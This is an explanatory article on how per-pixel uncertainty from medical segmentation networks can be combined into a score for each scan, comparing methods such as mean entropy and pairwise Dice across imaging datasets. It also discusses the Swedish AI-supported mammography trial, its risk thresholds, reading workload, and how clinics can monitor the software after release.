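A segmentation network gives an uncertainty for every pixel, but the hospital must decide whether to accept or check the whole scan. The pixel values therefore have to be combined into one number, in addition to the aggregation that classifiers use. The simplest choice is the mean over all pixels, which is known to be biased towards higher uncertainty for large objects. Networks are usually uncertain along the edge of an object, because annotators disagree slightly about where it lies, and large objects have longer edges.

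A network might correctly outline a large square tumour in a 10,000-pixel image but have an entropy of 0.6 at 400 pixels along the tumour's edge. In a second image of the same size, it might mark a small lesion that may not exist, with an entropy of 0.69 at all 100 of the lesion's pixels. The mean entropy is 0.024 for the first image and 0.007 for the second, so the correct outline looks more suspicious. Scoring each image by its most uncertain patch of 10 by 10 pixels reverses the order. If the lesion fills one patch, the second image scores 0.69, while the first scores about 0.2, from a patch at a corner of the tumour.

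Other methods ignore a band of pixels around each edge, or train a regression model to predict the Dice score from a few features, such as the size of the outlined region and the number of separate pieces. An ensemble produces several complete outlines, so another approach is to measure their agreement by averaging the Dice score over all pairs (ten pairs for five networks).

The table gives the average of 1 minus the Dice score on accepted scans, averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

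| Method | Brain tumour | Covid-19 | Heart | Kidney tumour | Prostate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single network, mean entropy | 0.201 | 0.365 | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.273 |
| Ensemble, mean entropy | 0.166 | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble, most uncertain patch | 0.140 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| Ensemble, edges ignored | 0.136 | 0.303 | 0.125 | 0.137 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble, trained on simple features | 0.115 | 0.254 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.365 |
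| Ensemble, pairwise Dice | 0.105 | 0.240 | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.230 |

All the ensemble rows use the same outlines, so they differ only in the order in which scans would be accepted. On four of the five collections, replacing the mean with pairwise Dice helped more than replacing a single network with an ensemble. A benchmark that used only the mean would have missed most of the ensemble's value. MC dropout with pairwise Dice was a close second and requires training only one network.

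The trained regression model did well except on the prostate scans, where it was far worse than the plain mean. Zenk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training set had only 26 scans. In *Better than average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues later compared the mean with alternatives on ten datasets. They also found the mean inferior, but no single alternative was best on every dataset.

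Pairwise Dice might have had an unfair advantage because it resembles the quality measure, but the order changed little when Zenk and colleagues repeated the ranking with a measure based on the distance between the predicted and correct boundaries. The Mahalanobis method was usually best at recognizing scans from a new source but was not among the best at finding bad outlines. The network may outline many scans from a new hospital well, even though all of them are unfamiliar.

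Pairwise Dice still misses errors that all the networks share. In one kidney scan, the networks outlined the same nonexistent extra kidney, so the score did not reveal the error. The score can also differ substantially from the outline's true quality, as it did on one Covid-19 scan. A hospital can't assume that a pairwise score of 0.9 means an outline with a Dice score of 0.9, so it has to set its threshold using local scans that experts have outlined.

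### The Swedish mammography trial

Unlike these studies, a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women measured what happened to patients. It compared two ways of reading screening mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, a standard practice called double reading. In the other group, a deep-learning system called Transpara gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it.

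| AI score | Approximate share | Reading |
|---|---:|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | One radiologist, who sees the score |
| 8–9 | 20% | One radiologist, who also sees marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 10% | Two radiologists, who see the score and marks |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one.

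| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in detection was statistically significant and consistent across ages and levels of breast density. It held for invasive cancers but not for those that had not spread beyond where they began. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio between the groups. This met the trial's main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not establish a reduction because the confidence interval includes 1.

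Interval cancers matter because the share of cancers detected at screening can rise without any benefit to patients. This happens if screening finds additional cancers that would never have caused symptoms but prevents no interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, gives detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. With 6.4 detected cancers and the control group's 1.76 interval cancers, the detected share would already be about 78%, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. The paper argues that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit.

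The trial tested a whole workflow, so it does not validate any uncertainty method from the benchmarks. No group used a different scoring method, and the trial can't separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of showing them the scores and marks. All the reading took place at one centre, on images from one make of machine.

### How the trial set its threshold

The trial's rule for calling in a second radiologist is a well-documented example of deferral to clinicians, although it uses cancer risk instead of uncertainty. If the probability of cancer is calibrated, risk and uncertainty would rank women in the same order up to 50% and in opposite orders above it. A woman with a 95% probability of cancer has low predictive uncertainty, but a screening programme has good reason to have two doctors read her images.

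In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explained that the ten score levels each hold about a tenth of examinations, so a cut-off at 10 fixes the workload in advance. In earlier studies with the same software version, that top tenth contained 87–90% of the cancers detected at screening and 45% of interval cancers. The trial used a second threshold of 9.8, chosen from the scores observed in the screening population, to flag the riskiest 1%. Radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

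The trial also had safeguards against failures. Examinations that the software could not process went to standard reading, and only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. After 80,000 women had enrolled, a safety analysis checked whether the AI group's detection rate was above a minimum of 3 cancers per 1,000. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group.

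Radiologists made 46,345 readings for about 40,000 women in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 for a similar number in the control group. That is 1.16 readings per woman instead of 2.08. The 1.16 is slightly above the 1.10 expected from the cut-off alone, partly because the count includes meetings about difficult cases, extra work that a benchmark's coverage figure omits.

A different design adds AI to the usual two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which any examination that the AI scored above a preset risk threshold went to a meeting of clinicians, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This gives the clinicians a chance to catch cancers that both radiologists missed, but it adds to their work.

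### Checks before and after release

A threshold that worked in one programme may not suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system detected 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The system raised slightly more false alarms and showed no systematic differences between demographic groups. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and found a dataset shift that required them to recalibrate the threshold.

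With about eight cancers per 1,000 women, the 9,266 cases in the trial run include roughly 75 cancers, so an estimated detection rate near 54% could be off by 11 percentage points in either direction. The same number of cases is enough to estimate the share above a threshold to within a percentage point, which is precise enough to reveal a shift. Comparing demographic groups requires the larger collection of past cases, because a group that makes up 10% of the women would have only seven or eight cancers in the trial run, compared with about 90 among the past mammograms.

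A software update can also change how many cancers reach a threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in the Swedish trial with a newer one on Norwegian data. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. The trial's results apply to the older version, so even though the newer one looks better, a clinic that updates should check again how many women score 10 and how many cancers score lower.

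The Norwegian study also found signs of a plateau. The newer version's AUROC for separating women with and without cancer was 0.928, and three other systems had scored between 0.921 and 0.928 on data from the same screening programme. The study suggests that AI working alone may be close to its maximum accuracy, and that the remaining challenge may be how best to combine it with radiologists. However, the scores come from separate studies, and their similarity alone isn't enough to tell saturation from stagnation.

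After release, a clinic can detect a problem much sooner by tracking the share of women above the threshold than by waiting for interval cancers, which can take two years to appear. If a clinic reads 1,000 examinations a week and about 100 usually score 10, a fall to 50 would be obvious within a week. It would also mean that half as many women were getting a second reader.

The share could stay stable even if the software were no longer selecting the right women, so the clinic should also track what proportion of the cancers it finds had a score of 10. At six detected cancers per 1,000 women, 50,000 examinations a year yield about 300 cancers, enough to measure that proportion to within about 4 percentage points. But if radiologists pay less attention to low-scoring images, they may miss more of the cancers there, which would inflate the proportion. The clinic would still need to follow up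 interval cancers to find those misses.
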